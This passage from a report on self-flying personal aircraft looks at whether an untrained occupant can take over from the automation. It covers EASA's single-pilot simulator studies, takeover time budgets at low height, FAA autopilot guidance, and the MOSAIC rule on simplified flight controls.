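Both copilots on Air France 447 were awake and at their seats, but the rider in a self-flying aircraft might be reading or asleep. The closest evidence on how such a rider would take over comes from airlines. Manufacturers asked EASA to consider letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. EASA commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty throughout, and its contractors ran two simulator studies.

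Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine airline crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario a passenger gradually became sicker, and in the other the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The "resting" pilot waited in a briefing room or coffee bar and returned about two minutes after being called. To allow for grogginess, the procedure barred that pilot from acting or helping with decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

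All nine pilots flying alone carried out the checklist actions for the hydraulic failure correctly. Three of them rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 even though the autopilot was still working, which Niedermeier and Buch interpret as close to or at their limit. One accidentally switched the autopilot off seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another warning sounded. In the medical scenario, a pilot chose to divert to a closed airport and discovered the mistake while explaining his plan to the returning colleague.

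Six of the nine returning pilots broke the waiting rule during the hydraulic failure, and five broke it in the medical scenario. Several called a fixed wait artificial, and some thought adrenaline would wake them sooner. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, warn that people judge their own grogginess badly and may overestimate how well they can perform.

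In the other study, the resting pilots really slept. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes tests of five crews in an A320 simulator early in the morning, after a short night. In three crews, the flying pilot had to wake the other because of an airport closure, after an average of about 38 minutes of sleep. An engine caught fire about four minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire well after the rest period.

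| Average time from fire warning | Two crews, rest long over | Three crews, one pilot just woken |
|---|---|---|
| Push the engine's fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Clear the fire warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Both groups took almost the same time to complete the urgent actions, and clearing the warning is not urgent. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to help, so his captain did both jobs. Speed may also be the wrong measure, since grogginess generally affects accuracy more. The pilots had woken from light sleep, which is easier to recover from than deep sleep.

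Four of the five pilots who stayed awake reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. One suggested that after a long period alone, the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

Samples of five and nine crews are too small to settle anything. In *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) add that regulators cannot make up for this with data from today's long-haul flights, because those flights carry extra pilots and so do not show how monotony affects someone flying alone.

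Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently show that the arrangement is as safe as two pilots on duty. They cite research in which sleep inertia, the impairment that follows waking, lasted up to 35 minutes. They also found no adequate replacement for a colleague who checks decisions and notices when the other pilot falls ill. In simulation, noticing this takes about 90 seconds on average. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends allowing large airliners to fly with a single pilot, so a redesigned cockpit might still make it safe enough.

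### Flights that crews saved

People also contribute to safety, though accidents alone would make a strong case for removing them altogether. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the FAA, describes the best-known example, United Airlines flight 232. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without normal flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had all considered this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it.

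The crew, helped by an off-duty instructor pilot travelling as a passenger, found they could steer roughly by giving one engine more power than the other. They reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived. Pilots who re-created the flight in a simulator could not control the aircraft with any precision, and investigators concluded that no one could have trained for the manoeuvre.

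Sarter and colleagues examined 14 such flights. One of them, Qantas flight 72 in 2008, is a useful comparison with the 737 MAX. The A330's flight computers acted on false data about the angle of the airflow and pitched the nose down sharply, injuring many people on board, but the crew regained control and landed.

Sarter and colleagues chose these flights for their good outcomes, so the flights cannot show how often people succeed, and neither can the incidents that Neogi and colleagues cite. They also don't show that software could never do the same. The crew of flight 232 worked out how to steer with engine power while in the air, but now that engineers know an aircraft might need this, they could program a computer to do it.

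Nobody has a reliable count of the accidents pilots have prevented. Investigators examine every crash in detail, but a flight that lands safely after a problem may leave little record. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a report on a joint NASA and FAA simulator test, notes that the crew is cited as a cause in over 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft, while little or no quantitative data exists on accidents that crews averted. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) report that up to 80% of accidents involve human error. They argue that this figure has encouraged plans to remove people from aviation, and that those plans don't account for what people do well.

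ALPA, the US pilots' union, estimates in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) that pilots intervene about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The estimate starts from observations that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. Between 2007 and 2016, airlines worldwide completed about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident, which implies about 126,000 flights with a malfunction per accident. If 80% of accidents involve human error, dividing by 0.8 gives ALPA's figure.

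ALPA's arithmetic is correct, but its figure doesn't measure how many flights pilots saved. Many malfunctions are minor, and automation could have handled some of the others. Estimating what pilots add would require knowing how each flight would have ended without them. ALPA also has an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit. Still, its figure is a fair reminder that accident statistics alone exaggerate how often people make things worse.

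### From an airline crew to an untrained owner

Most of this evidence comes from professional pilots in two-pilot airliners, and Sarter and colleagues explicitly exclude private flying from their study. Applying it to a personal aircraft owner who has never learned to fly requires separating the findings that hold for people in general from those specific to airline pilots.

The limits on attention and on thinking under stress should apply to everyone. A 2005 NASA paper, which the US safety board cited after the MAX crashes, describes them as limits that all people have when threatened or overloaded. An owner will need time to understand a failure, just as a pilot does, and conflicting alarms will confuse the owner at least as much.

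Short flights may help with vigilance. The EH216-S's 25-minute limit is slightly shorter than the half hour after which Mackworth's subjects lost their effectiveness. But those subjects were trying hard to pay attention, while an owner who has made the same trip 50 times without incident has little reason to watch at all. Short flights are worse for a sleeping passenger, because the most severe sleep inertia lasts longer than the whole flight.

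Skill fade affects airline pilots, but an untrained owner has no flying skills to lose or to restore through refresher training. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned by operating them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience. An owner who has only ever ridden in automated aircraft, like those later generations, has no experience of manual control.

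The rescues probably apply least to personal aircraft. Flight 232 had several experienced pilots, one of them an instructor, who improvised using knowledge from years of flying. An owner flying alone lacks that knowledge and has nobody to catch a mistake, such as choosing a closed airport. In EASA's studies, a qualified pilot was always flying while the other woke up. If the only person in a two-seater is asleep, the automation has to keep flying safely until they are ready to take over, but the automation may have failed.

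Losing control of the aircraft may be less of a danger for the owner of a fly-by-wire eVTOL than for an airline pilot. The eVTOL's computers always run the motion loop, so the owner could not make the kind of raw control inputs that stalled Air France 447 unless the computers' own protections failed. This could remove a large source of accidents. Carl Dietrich told an industry webinar that pilots of small aircraft and helicopters have a fatal loss of control about once in every 100,000 flight hours, and that this rate has not improved meaningfully. The owner would mostly handle the mission loop, which takes judgment but less dexterity.

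Simulator studies with non-pilots have mostly tested whether they can fly an aircraft whose controls are working. In the early 2010s, the EU's myCopter project used simulated personal aircraft to find out which kinds of control response people without flying experience could manage. Frank Delsing, who worked on the US Air Force's eVTOL programme, said that even journalists who were not pilots quickly learned to fly a simulated F-35B with its unified controls. These results are encouraging for ordinary flight, but they do not show how well non-pilots would take over from automation. A better test would have non-pilots make many uneventful trips, then introduce a failure without warning while they were looking at their phones. It would record whether they chose the right action and how quickly they reacted.

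## Takeover by the person on board: time, warnings and controls

An onboard takeover is a chain of events, each of which takes time. A fault occurs, a monitor detects it, and a warning sounds. The person on board works out what the warning means, decides what to do and moves the controls. The aircraft then needs time and height to recover. The takeover works only if

detection + warning + understanding + decision + action < *T*

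where *T* is the time from the fault to the last moment at which a recovery can still succeed. The recovery itself affects *T*, because an aircraft that needs more height to recover has to start sooner.

Designers can shorten any term on the left or lengthen *T*, such as by making the aircraft fly higher or limiting how quickly the automation can move it. A fast reaction alone is not enough. The copilot of Air France 447, for example, took the controls at once but never completed the "understanding" step.

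### Two failures at 60 metres

If all the rotors lose thrust while the two-seater is hovering at 60 m, it falls ½*gt*² metres in *t* seconds, ignoring air resistance, and hits the ground after √(2 × 60 ÷ 9.81), or about 3.5 seconds. If the occupant takes 3 seconds to respond, the aircraft has fallen 44 m, has 16 m left and is dropping at about 106 km/h. Even if full thrust returned at that instant, the rotors would have to push with 3.8 times the aircraft's weight to stop it before it hit the ground.

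If the rotors can produce thrust of 1.5 times the aircraft's weight, they must start to slow it before it has fallen more than a third of its height. From 60 m, that makes *T* about 2 seconds. An occupant who needed 4 seconds would have to be hovering at about 235 m, nearly twice the EH216-S's ceiling. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the occupant can restore thrust, which is impossible if every motor has stopped for good.

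Now suppose the rotors work but the software wrongly commands a descent at 5 m/s. The aircraft would reach the ground in 12 seconds. If it can slow down at 2 m/s², stopping takes about 6 m of height, so *T* is just under 11 seconds. An occupant who responds after 4 seconds stops the aircraft about 34 m above the ground.

The same fault is much more dangerous lower down. At 15 m, *T* is less than 2 seconds. An occupant who needs 4 seconds can save the aircraft only if the descent begins above about 26 m. An occupant who first has to put down a phone and needs 10 seconds can save it only if the descent begins above about 56 m. Every vertical take-off and landing passes through these heights, so for part of every flight the occupant can't react in time to save the aircraft from this fault.

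The descent may also be hard to notice. Once the aircraft is sinking at a constant speed, the occupant feels no acceleration and could mistake a 5 m/s descent for a normal landing. The occupant may therefore not use the extra time that a slow fault allows, whereas a sudden fault is obvious but leaves little time to respond.

A person on board can therefore serve as a backup for faults that develop over many seconds and leave the aircraft stable and its controls working. Examples are an unwanted descent that starts well above the ground, a route into bad weather or a landing site with people on it. The automation must handle on its own a loss of thrust, a loss of stability and nearly any fault close to the ground.

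### How long test pilots have to wait

Regulators already use a time budget of this kind to test autopilots. The FAA's guidance for airliners, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), divides a test into four steps: inserting the failure, recognizing it, reacting and recovering. Testers insert the failure in the most critical conditions, including the worst combination of weight, balance and speed. The test pilot then waits before recovering, to simulate the delay of a pilot who was not expecting the failure.

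Manufacturers should normally allow at least 1 second for recognition and must justify assuming less. In cruise, the reaction delay brings the total to at least 4 seconds, the same figure that regulators accepted for pilots' response to an MCAS failure on the 737 MAX. A fall from 60 m takes less time than that.

Helicopter guidance has allowed less time than airliner guidance. The table compares the airliner delays with those in the FAA's *Approval Basis for Automatic Stabilization Equipment (ASE) Installations in Rotorcraft* (1963), as amended in 1964. The helicopter values are now only of historical interest.

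| Phase of flight | Airliner: delay after the pilot recognises the failure | Helicopter, 1964: delay after the aircraft responds to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 3 seconds | 1 to 3 seconds |
| Climb | 3 seconds | 1 second |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second | None |
| Approach | 1 second | Not listed separately |
| Landing | None in the final phase, for example below 80 feet | None |
| Hover | Does not apply | None |

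The FAA still lists the airliner guidance as active, in a version that includes Change 2. For large helicopters, the current document is the FAA's *Certification of Transport Category Rotorcraft* (2008), which now includes nine sets of changes. The seventh set was the standard for an automatic landing function on Leonardo's AW169 helicopter. *Automatic Landing from Hover for Conventional Helicopters*, by Gadarco, Capocchiano and colleagues, reports that this set calls for the pilot to recognise a failure and react within half a second during landing.

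These delays depend on what the pilot is doing. The airliner guidance assumes that pilots on approach are watching the aircraft's performance carefully, so it allows them less time to react than in cruise. The AW169 pilot has hands and feet off the controls during an automatic landing but is still expected to be attentive. A passenger reading a book in the same hover would need more time to react, but *T* would stay the same.

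The FAA explained in 1968 that pilots first learn of an autopilot malfunction from a deviation in the flight path, an abnormal movement of the controls or a reliable warning. It considered delays of 3 seconds and 1 second reasonable if counted from when the pilot recognised the malfunction. Operating procedures at the time also required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot constantly. In a 1999 Federal Register policy notice, the FAA still expected crews to detect when a function they were not performing by hand had become unsafe, and to correct it in time.

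In a note in its 1964 helicopter guidance, the FAA wanted the delays assumed for engine failures re-examined if better stability let the pilot relax enough to justify a delay of more than 1 second in cruise. A relaxed pilot responds more slowly to any emergency, so an eVTOL maker that encourages its customers to read during the flight would have to assume slow responses to all emergencies, not only to failures of the automation.

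### Warnings that leave time to act

An earlier warning gives the occupant more time to respond. If the warning comes only when the automation disengages, much of that time is lost, because the autopilot may have been having trouble controlling the aircraft for a while, as it had before a China Airlines 747 dived near San Francisco.

If an autopilot has to hold a sustained sideways command, the cause may be ice on one wing, a fuel imbalance or uneven thrust. The aircraft should alert the crew while the autopilot can still control it, so that they have their hands on the controls before the autopilot disconnects. The FAA calls this "bark before bite". It also prefers the autopilot to stay engaged in these conditions. An eVTOL could give a similar alert when one motor has to run unusually hard to make up for another.

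A more sensitive alarm gives earlier warning but also goes off more often for no good reason. An owner who has ignored 20 false alarms may ignore the next one. The FAA tells designers to set thresholds so that crews will not regard the alarms as a nuisance, but the right setting depends on how the occupant behaves as well as on the fault.

When an airliner's autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visual and audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. The sound should last long enough for the crew to recognise it, but not so long that they cannot talk to each other. The helicopter rule in the *Code of Federal Regulations* covers stabilisation and other automatic systems. It requires a warning of any failure that could become unsafe if the pilot does not know about it, and the warning must be clear even to a pilot whose attention is elsewhere.

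A good warning also shortens the "understanding" and "decision" steps. "Flight control fault" leaves the occupant to diagnose the problem, whereas "Unplanned descent: press HOLD" gives them both the problem and the remedy. Yamac Sagirli, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility*, conclude that the interface of a partly automated eVTOL must show what the automation is doing and where a human needs to intervene.

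But if the software can identify both the fault and the remedy, it can usually apply the remedy faster than a person can read the message. The AW169's landing function, for example, monitors a measure of vertical speed that the control software does not use. If the helicopter sinks too fast, the function disengages the landing mode and stops the descent. Asking the occupant makes more sense when the software cannot reliably identify the fault or the remedy, or when the choice requires judgment, such as whether a field is safe to land in. In those cases the software cannot give a specific instruction, so the person needs more time and more knowledge.

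### Controls that work after the failure

A takeover control is useless if it depends on the failed system. Under the helicopter rule in the eCFR, pilots must be able to counter a failure initially, without exceptional skill or strength, by moving the flight controls in the normal direction and switching off the failed system. The helicopter must also remain safely controllable after any single failure of an automatic system.

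This is harder to achieve in an eVTOL, where the stick only sends inputs to a computer. If the stick and the automation both rely on one faulty height sensor, taking over does not remove the fault. The occupant's commands need a route to the rotors that avoids the failed part, which may require a separate computer, sensors and power supply. Similarly, the two-seater's landing button cannot protect against a computer failure if it relies on the same computer to land.

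The occupant also has to find the control quickly. On an airliner, pilots must be able to disconnect the autopilot with one hand on the control wheel and the other on the thrust levers. The FAA adds that they should not have to look for the button or change their grip. If the safety analysis shows that pilots need another way to disconnect it, other than pulling a circuit breaker, designers have to consider whether that method is independent of the main button and whether it could fail unnoticed.

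### Handing over without a jolt

A takeover can cause an accident, even when it is the right decision, if the aircraft lurches as control passes to the person. The FAA limits this disturbance, which it calls a transient. When an airliner's autopilot disconnects in normal conditions, the FAA allows only a minor transient, which might slightly increase the crew's workload or cause passengers some discomfort. In rare or abnormal conditions, it allows a significant transient, which could cause non-fatal injuries, but the crew must still be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

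If a pilot pushes against an engaged autopilot, the automatic trim should not build up a hidden opposing correction, which can jolt the aircraft when the autopilot disconnects. If the autopilot is designed to stay engaged while the pilot overrides it, suddenly letting go of the controls must not create a hazard.

An eVTOL can also jolt its occupant at takeover if a centred stick means "stop". If the stick took effect immediately while the aircraft was flying forward at 40 m/s, the aircraft would brake hard even though the occupant hadn't moved the stick. The new controls should start from the aircraft's current speed and direction and change them only when the occupant moves the stick.

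### Who has control?

During a takeover, the occupant needs to know whether the aircraft is following their commands or the computer's. A selector switch can be set to "manual" when the computer has not changed mode, so neither the airliner guidance nor the helicopter autopilot rule in the eCFR accepts the switch's position as an indication of what the autopilot is doing.

The FAA asks airliner makers to show the active mode in the pilot's forward view, in a different place and colour from modes that are armed but not yet active. A mode change can flash or appear in a box for about ten seconds. The agency acknowledges that crews under pressure have missed such changes, so it asks designers to consider what would happen if a crew missed one and to add an alert if necessary.

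These measures show a pilot what an autopilot is doing. In a two-seater with a remote supervisor, the occupant, the supervisor or the software could be in control. A display marked "manual" would not show the occupant which of the two humans is in control. This can be unclear even in an ordinary cockpit. On Air France 447, one copilot took control and the other took it back almost immediately without announcing it.

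According to Gadarco and colleagues, the AW169 helicopter's automatic descent stops if the pilot touches the controls. The pilot can then move the helicopter to a new spot, and the descent resumes once the helicopter is steady there and the pilot lets go. Trained pilots know this, but an untrained occupant might let go expecting the helicopter to stay where it is.

### Taking over by accident

A control that is easy to use in an emergency is also easy to use by mistake. In the EASA study of pilots flying alone, one pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after a failure. The design of a personal aircraft also has to allow for an elbow or bag bumping the control, or a curious child playing with it.

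Airliners rely partly on the force applied to the controls to distinguish a deliberate takeover from accidental contact. An autopilot should disconnect when a pilot clearly means to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into a seat. The FAA says a force of 25 pounds has proved suitable on some aircraft outside the approach, and it has accepted higher forces for some approaches and landings. It notes that the figures may differ for a sidestick. A threshold that suits an airline pilot could be too high for a frail passenger, but lowering it would make accidental disconnection more likely.

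Designers could require two actions, such as lifting a cover and then pressing a button, but the second action uses up part of *T*. A better approach is to make an accidental takeover fairly harmless. If the occupant's first touch made the aircraft hold its height and position, bumping the stick would delay the flight rather than put the aircraft into a dive. Holding position uses battery power and is not always safe near other traffic, so the aircraft would still have to prompt the occupant for instructions and resume its flight if there was no response.

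### Why a multicopter cannot simply revert to manual

All these measures assume that a person could fly the aircraft without the automation. This is true of most aeroplanes. USHST, a volunteer team from US government and industry, explains in *Loss-of-Control In-Flight Mitigation through Installation of Stability Augmentation and Autopilot Systems* (2021) that a disoriented aeroplane pilot can usually let go of the controls and the aircraft will return to its last balanced condition, but that helicopters lack this natural stability.

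Helicopter pilots can manage without it, but doing so takes skill and attention. USHST's analysts examined 104 fatal US helicopter accidents from 2009 to 2013. Half fell into the three most common categories: loss of control in flight, unintended flight into cloud, and collisions during low flying.

A multicopter is harder still, for two reasons. The first is that it has little tendency to level itself. When it tilts, its thrust tilts with it and pushes it sideways. If uneven thrust makes the aircraft roll faster by 10 degrees per second every second, it will have tilted 5 degrees after one second and 45 degrees after three. At 45 degrees, only about 70% of the thrust is holding it up, so it also starts to fall.

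The other reason is that no single rotor corresponds to anything a pilot wants to do. On a typical multicopter with four fixed rotors, rolling right means speeding up both rotors on the left and slowing both on the right. Turning the nose means speeding up the two rotors that spin in one direction and slowing the other two. The speed of each rotor therefore combines four demands:

rotor command = lift ± roll ± pitch ± turn

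The signs differ from rotor to rotor. A pilot with four levers would have to keep working out all four combinations while the aircraft was tipping over. Some eVTOLs have 18 motors, and Head reports that keeping such aircraft steady takes dozens of small adjustments every second. Carl Dietrich of Jump Aero saw no point in giving them a "direct law", a backup mode that passes the pilot's inputs straight to the aircraft's controls.

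A winged eVTOL may be easier to control in cruise, when its wings and tail can steady it. Its pilot might be able to fly it by hand using ordinary control surfaces. To land, it would have to either use a runway like an aeroplane, if its landing gear and speed allowed, or slow down into the phase of flight where it depends most on its computers.

"Manual" flight in a multicopter must therefore mean giving directions while a computer balances the rotors, as the EH216-S's ground crew do. If that computer fails, the backup has to be another automatic system. US rules for small helicopters that fly on instruments show what this requires. Under Appendix B of Part 27, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a failure of the stabilisation system that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". After any other stabilisation failure, the helicopter must remain safely controllable and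 must not be tiring to fly for long periods.

USHST's practical test for the appendix is whether a helicopter that loses one critical system in cloud can still reach its destination, attempt an approach, break it off and fly to an alternative, without exceptional skill from the pilot. If it can't, the system needs a backup or better reliability. A multicopter that loses stabilisation would fail this test even on a clear day. Its makers cannot count on the pilot to recover, so they have to make the loss of stabilisation extremely improbable.

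### What the occupant would have to bring

If a manufacturer relies on the occupant to handle certain failures, the occupant must be able to do so on every flight. According to GAMA, a trade association for aircraft manufacturers quoted by Head, a person responsible for a function needs training for it, and automation responsible for a function must be more reliable than a comparable pilot.

The most obvious drawback of relying on the occupant to take over is the training it requires. Easy controls help the occupant fly, but they must still judge which warning matters, whether the aircraft can reach a landing site and when leaving the automation alone would be safer. Head points out that pilots who back up automation need as much skill as before and more knowledge, because they have to recognise what kind of failure has occurred.

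The occupant would also have to practise taking over. Suppose an owner makes 200 trips a year and the automation needs help once in 10,000 trips. The owner would then take over once in 50 years, on average. Ordinary use would never keep the skill fresh, so the owner would need regular drills with unexpected failures, probably in a simulator. More reliable automation would make these drills feel more pointless, but they would still be necessary as long as the manufacturer relied on the owner to take over.

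Keeping an owner attentive is harder than training them. An owner who has to respond within 4 seconds cannot sleep, watch a film or turn round to look after a child. They would have to spend the trip watching a machine that almost never fails, which people do badly. If the owner has several minutes to respond, for example to choose between two landing sites, they can do something else during the trip, as long as the alarm can get their attention.

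The need for a fit reserve narrows the market further. A person who acts as the reserve has to be awake, sober and well enough to respond, and able to see or hear the warnings and reach the controls. Someone who had been drinking, a child, a patient on the way to hospital and some older or disabled people therefore could not travel alone. Many of them cannot drive either, and they would gain the most from an aircraft that flew itself. A sudden illness during the flight could also leave the aircraft without a reserve.

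These demands remove much of the appeal of a self-flying personal aircraft. Its owner would not have to fly by hand, but would need lessons, regular drills and perhaps a medical check, and would have to pay attention for the whole trip. That is close to being a pilot, but with far less flying practice.

A manufacturer can still give the passenger a way to help without relying on that help. A passenger might smell smoke before a sensor detects it, or see people standing on the landing pad. With a few minutes of training beforehand, the passenger can respond by pressing a button that makes the aircraft wait or land elsewhere. But if the manufacturer promises that passengers can sleep during the flight, the aircraft must be safe enough when nobody presses the button.

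## Simplified controls: pilots who direct the aircraft but cannot fly it by hand

US rules already describe an aircraft much like the self-flying two-seater, whose only flying control is a landing button, except that the rules require a licensed pilot in the seat. They are part of MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification), which the FAA published in July 2025 to overhaul its rules for light-sport aircraft, a category of small aircraft for private flying and training. Section 22.180 lets a manufacturer designate a light-sport aircraft as having "simplified flight controls", which means the automation always flies and the pilot only directs it.

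MOSAIC also made the category much larger. According to Gleim Aviation's *The FAA MOSAIC Final Rule Is Fully in Effect* (2026), the rule removed the old weight limit, allows four seats in aeroplanes and two in other aircraft, and lets helicopters and powered-lift qualify. The new pilot rules took effect on 22 October 2025, and the aircraft rules, including section 22.180, on 24 July 2026.

### What the aircraft must do

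The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls* (2025) sets three conditions for the simplified flight controls designation. All three differ from the FAA's 2023 proposal, summarised in *A Piece of the MOSAIC*, a commentary by the law firm Adams and Reese.

| Condition | Proposal, 2023 | Final rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the pilot controls | Only the flight path, or the pilot intervenes, without directly moving control surfaces or adjusting power | Automation handles flight path and power; the pilot can only intervene, and has no primary flight controls |
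| Loss of control | The design inherently prevents it, whatever the pilot does | The design inherently prevents it in likely circumstances, whatever the pilot does |
| Ending the flight | The pilot can quickly and safely discontinue it | The pilot can quickly and safely discontinue or alter it |

Both versions also require a safeguard against setting off the last function by accident.

The first condition rules out manual takeover. The proposal would apparently have let a pilot steer the flight path continuously, as long as computers decided how to move the control surfaces and set the power. This would have put the pilot in the manoeuvre loop, like the pilot of Joby's S4. The final wording says the pilot can "only intervene", which seems to put the pilot on that loop. The automation already has a path to follow, and the pilot steps in to change it.

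The second condition makes the automation responsible for keeping the aircraft under control. In 2023 the FAA explained that the design would have to block hazardous commands and keep the aircraft within its operating limits. On an aircraft with several engines, it would also have to cope with uneven thrust after one failed. The automation was to prevent loss of control "under all circumstances", a phrase that Adams and Reese emphasise. No designer can promise that, because no software could keep control after a collision or a broken wing. The final rule covers only "likely circumstances", but section 22.180 does not define "likely".

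This concession is sensible by itself but fits poorly with the first condition. Together they mean that in unlikely circumstances the automation is not required to cope, and the pilot has no primary controls to take over with. This matters little in a multicopter, because nobody could balance its rotors by hand anyway. It may matter more in a simplified aeroplane, which a trained pilot might have landed safely after the automation failed. Whether removing the controls improves safety depends on how many aircraft pilots would have saved after such failures, and how many working aircraft they would have crashed by flying manually.

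### What "discontinue" can mean

Under the third condition, the pilot can redirect or stop the flight but cannot take it over. The pilot no longer has to steady a failing aircraft, but a command works only if the automation can carry it out. These commands are therefore useful for problems outside the software, such as smoke, a sick passenger or a storm ahead, and much less useful when the software has failed.

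According to Adams and Reese, the FAA interpreted "discontinue" broadly in 2023. It could mean landing immediately, returning to the departure point, diverting to another site, changing course, or circling or hovering at low altitude until the danger had passed. The final text adds "or alter", perhaps because changing course does not usually mean discontinuing a flight. It does not specify whether an aircraft must offer both ways to respond, discontinuing and altering the flight, which of the FAA's options it needs, or how fast "quickly" is.

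The safest option depends on where the aircraft is. Over a city, landing at once could mean coming down in a busy street, so the aircraft would usually have to divert to a known landing site.

Over water, landing at once means ditching. Suppose the pilot smells smoke 14 km into a 20 km crossing. A frightened pilot who pressed "return" would make the situation worse, because in still air flying back takes more than twice as long as continuing to the far shore, 6 km away.

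Waiting is dangerous when the battery is low. Suppose a winged eVTOL cruises at 150 km/h and uses four times as much power in the hover as in cruise. Each minute of hovering then uses as much energy as four minutes of cruising, or 10 km of range. If the aircraft has 15 km of range left on top of the energy it needs to land, hovering for 90 seconds while people clear the landing pad uses up all of that range, and the aircraft can no longer divert to another site.

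A pilot who chooses among these options needs to understand range, weather and landing sites, which is much of what a conventional pilot learns. If one button leaves the choice to the software, the pilot decides only when to break off the flight, and the aircraft needs an automatic system that can find a safe place to land. A designer could combine the two by showing only the options the aircraft has enough energy to complete, and having the software choose if the pilot does not.

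### Who may fly one

Pilots with any grade of certificate may fly these aircraft, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*. The pilot in command must hold the right rating or privilege for the aircraft's category and class, such as helicopters. Whatever their certificate, they must also train on the particular model and get an instructor's endorsement.

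The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Operations for Sport Pilots*, a draft advisory circular, explains what pilots in different positions have to do:

| The pilot's position | What they need |
|---|---|
| Already rated for that category and class | Training and an endorsement for the model |
| Seeking a first certificate in a simplified aircraft | A practical test, after which they may fly only that make and model |
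| Qualified on one simplified model, wants another of the same category and class | Training and an endorsement for the new model |
| Qualified only on a simplified model, wants a conventional aircraft of the same category and class | Another practical test |

The FAA sets no minimum training hours for an endorsement because it leaves the instructor to judge when the pilot is ready. For the certificate itself, a sport pilot who wants to fly simplified helicopters must log at least 30 hours in helicopters, including 15 hours of flight training, of which five are solo. The fact sheet lists reduced flight hours among the benefits of simplified controls, but 30 hours is still a lot for someone who mainly wants to choose a destination.

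Time in these aircraft counts for less towards higher qualifications. For example, a commercial helicopter certificate requires 35 hours as pilot in command of a helicopter, and hours in a simplified helicopter do not count. The FAA makes an exception for private pilot candidates who take the test in a simplified aircraft. The restriction is reasonable because someone who has only directed the automation has not practised hovering by hand.

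The first instructors also need training. The FAA's solution is to use the manufacturer's pilots, who will have gained experience with the aircraft during its certification.

The easiest route is the sport pilot certificate, which allows the pilot to carry one passenger. It covers helicopters only if they have simplified controls, and it does not cover powered-lift. The owner of the two-seater would therefore need at least a private certificate with a powered-lift rating, a type rating under Part 194 and the endorsement for the model. Adams and Reese see no reason why a sport pilot could not fly a suitably automated powered-lift as safely as a helicopter. The current rules impose a heavy training burden for the kind of aircraft that simplified controls seem to suit best.

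### The dispute over joysticks

Several manufacturers had expected the designation to cover aircraft with a joystick. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes designs in which the pilot tells the aircraft to climb, turn or slow down and the automation works out how. Most of the industry, including the eVTOL makers Air and Jump Aero and the flight-control developer Skyryse, had settled on conventional-looking controls for giving these commands. Such companies hoped MOSAIC would open a market of sport pilots who could learn to fly with less training.

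However, in the preamble explaining the final rule, the FAA classes joysticks, yokes and control sticks as primary flight controls. On that reading, an aircraft with any of these cannot have simplified controls.

The companies have a good argument, because a stick in these aircraft only sends requests to a computer, and a touchscreen could send the same ones. But a pilot can use a stick without looking at it, and in turbulence a stick is easier to hold than a screen is to touch accurately.

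The FAA's position also has some logic. A stick lets the pilot steer continuously, whereas the final text allows the pilot only to intervene in a flight the automation is conducting. A familiar stick could also lead a pilot to expect direct control the aircraft does not provide. The two sides disagree about whether "simplified" refers only to what the computers do with a command, as it largely did in the 2023 proposal, or also to how much of the flight the pilot steers.

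The preamble is not part of the regulation, so later guidance could interpret the condition more generously. The regulation is less likely to change soon, since the FAA said in its *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions* that it would not amend the final rule.

### A designation without a standard

The manufacturer of a light-sport aircraft declares that the aircraft meets industry standards that the FAA has accepted as a means of compliance. The FAA then certifies each aircraft but does not approve the design. The agency may audit the first aircraft of a new model if it has the resources. This system is cheaper than type certification, but a manufacturer cannot use it for a feature that no accepted standard covers.

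On 16 July 2026 the FAA accepted ASTM standards for light-sport aeroplanes, gliders, powered-lift and gyroplanes, with comments open until 17 August. According to AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards*, none of them allows a manufacturer to claim simplified controls. The FAA's *Part 22 Subpart B Accepted MOC for Light-Sport Category Gyroplane* explains that ASTM had not submitted a standard for simplified controls (section 22.180) and the FAA had not accepted one from anyone else, so manufacturers were "not eligible" for the designation. Gleim Aviation also listed further guidance on simplified controls as still to come.

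The rest of the light-sport category is in use. *AutoGyro Secures First Gyroplane Certification Under MOSAIC* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Cavalon gyroplane received its light-sport certificate in November.

Helicopters also lacked a second standard. ASTM has published a general standard for them, the *Standard Specification for Integration for Light Sport Helicopter* (2026), but the FAA did not include it in the July package. Kitplanes, a magazine for aircraft builders, reported that helicopters were expected in the next notice. Sport pilots may fly only helicopters with simplified controls, so they cannot fly any until the FAA accepts both standards.

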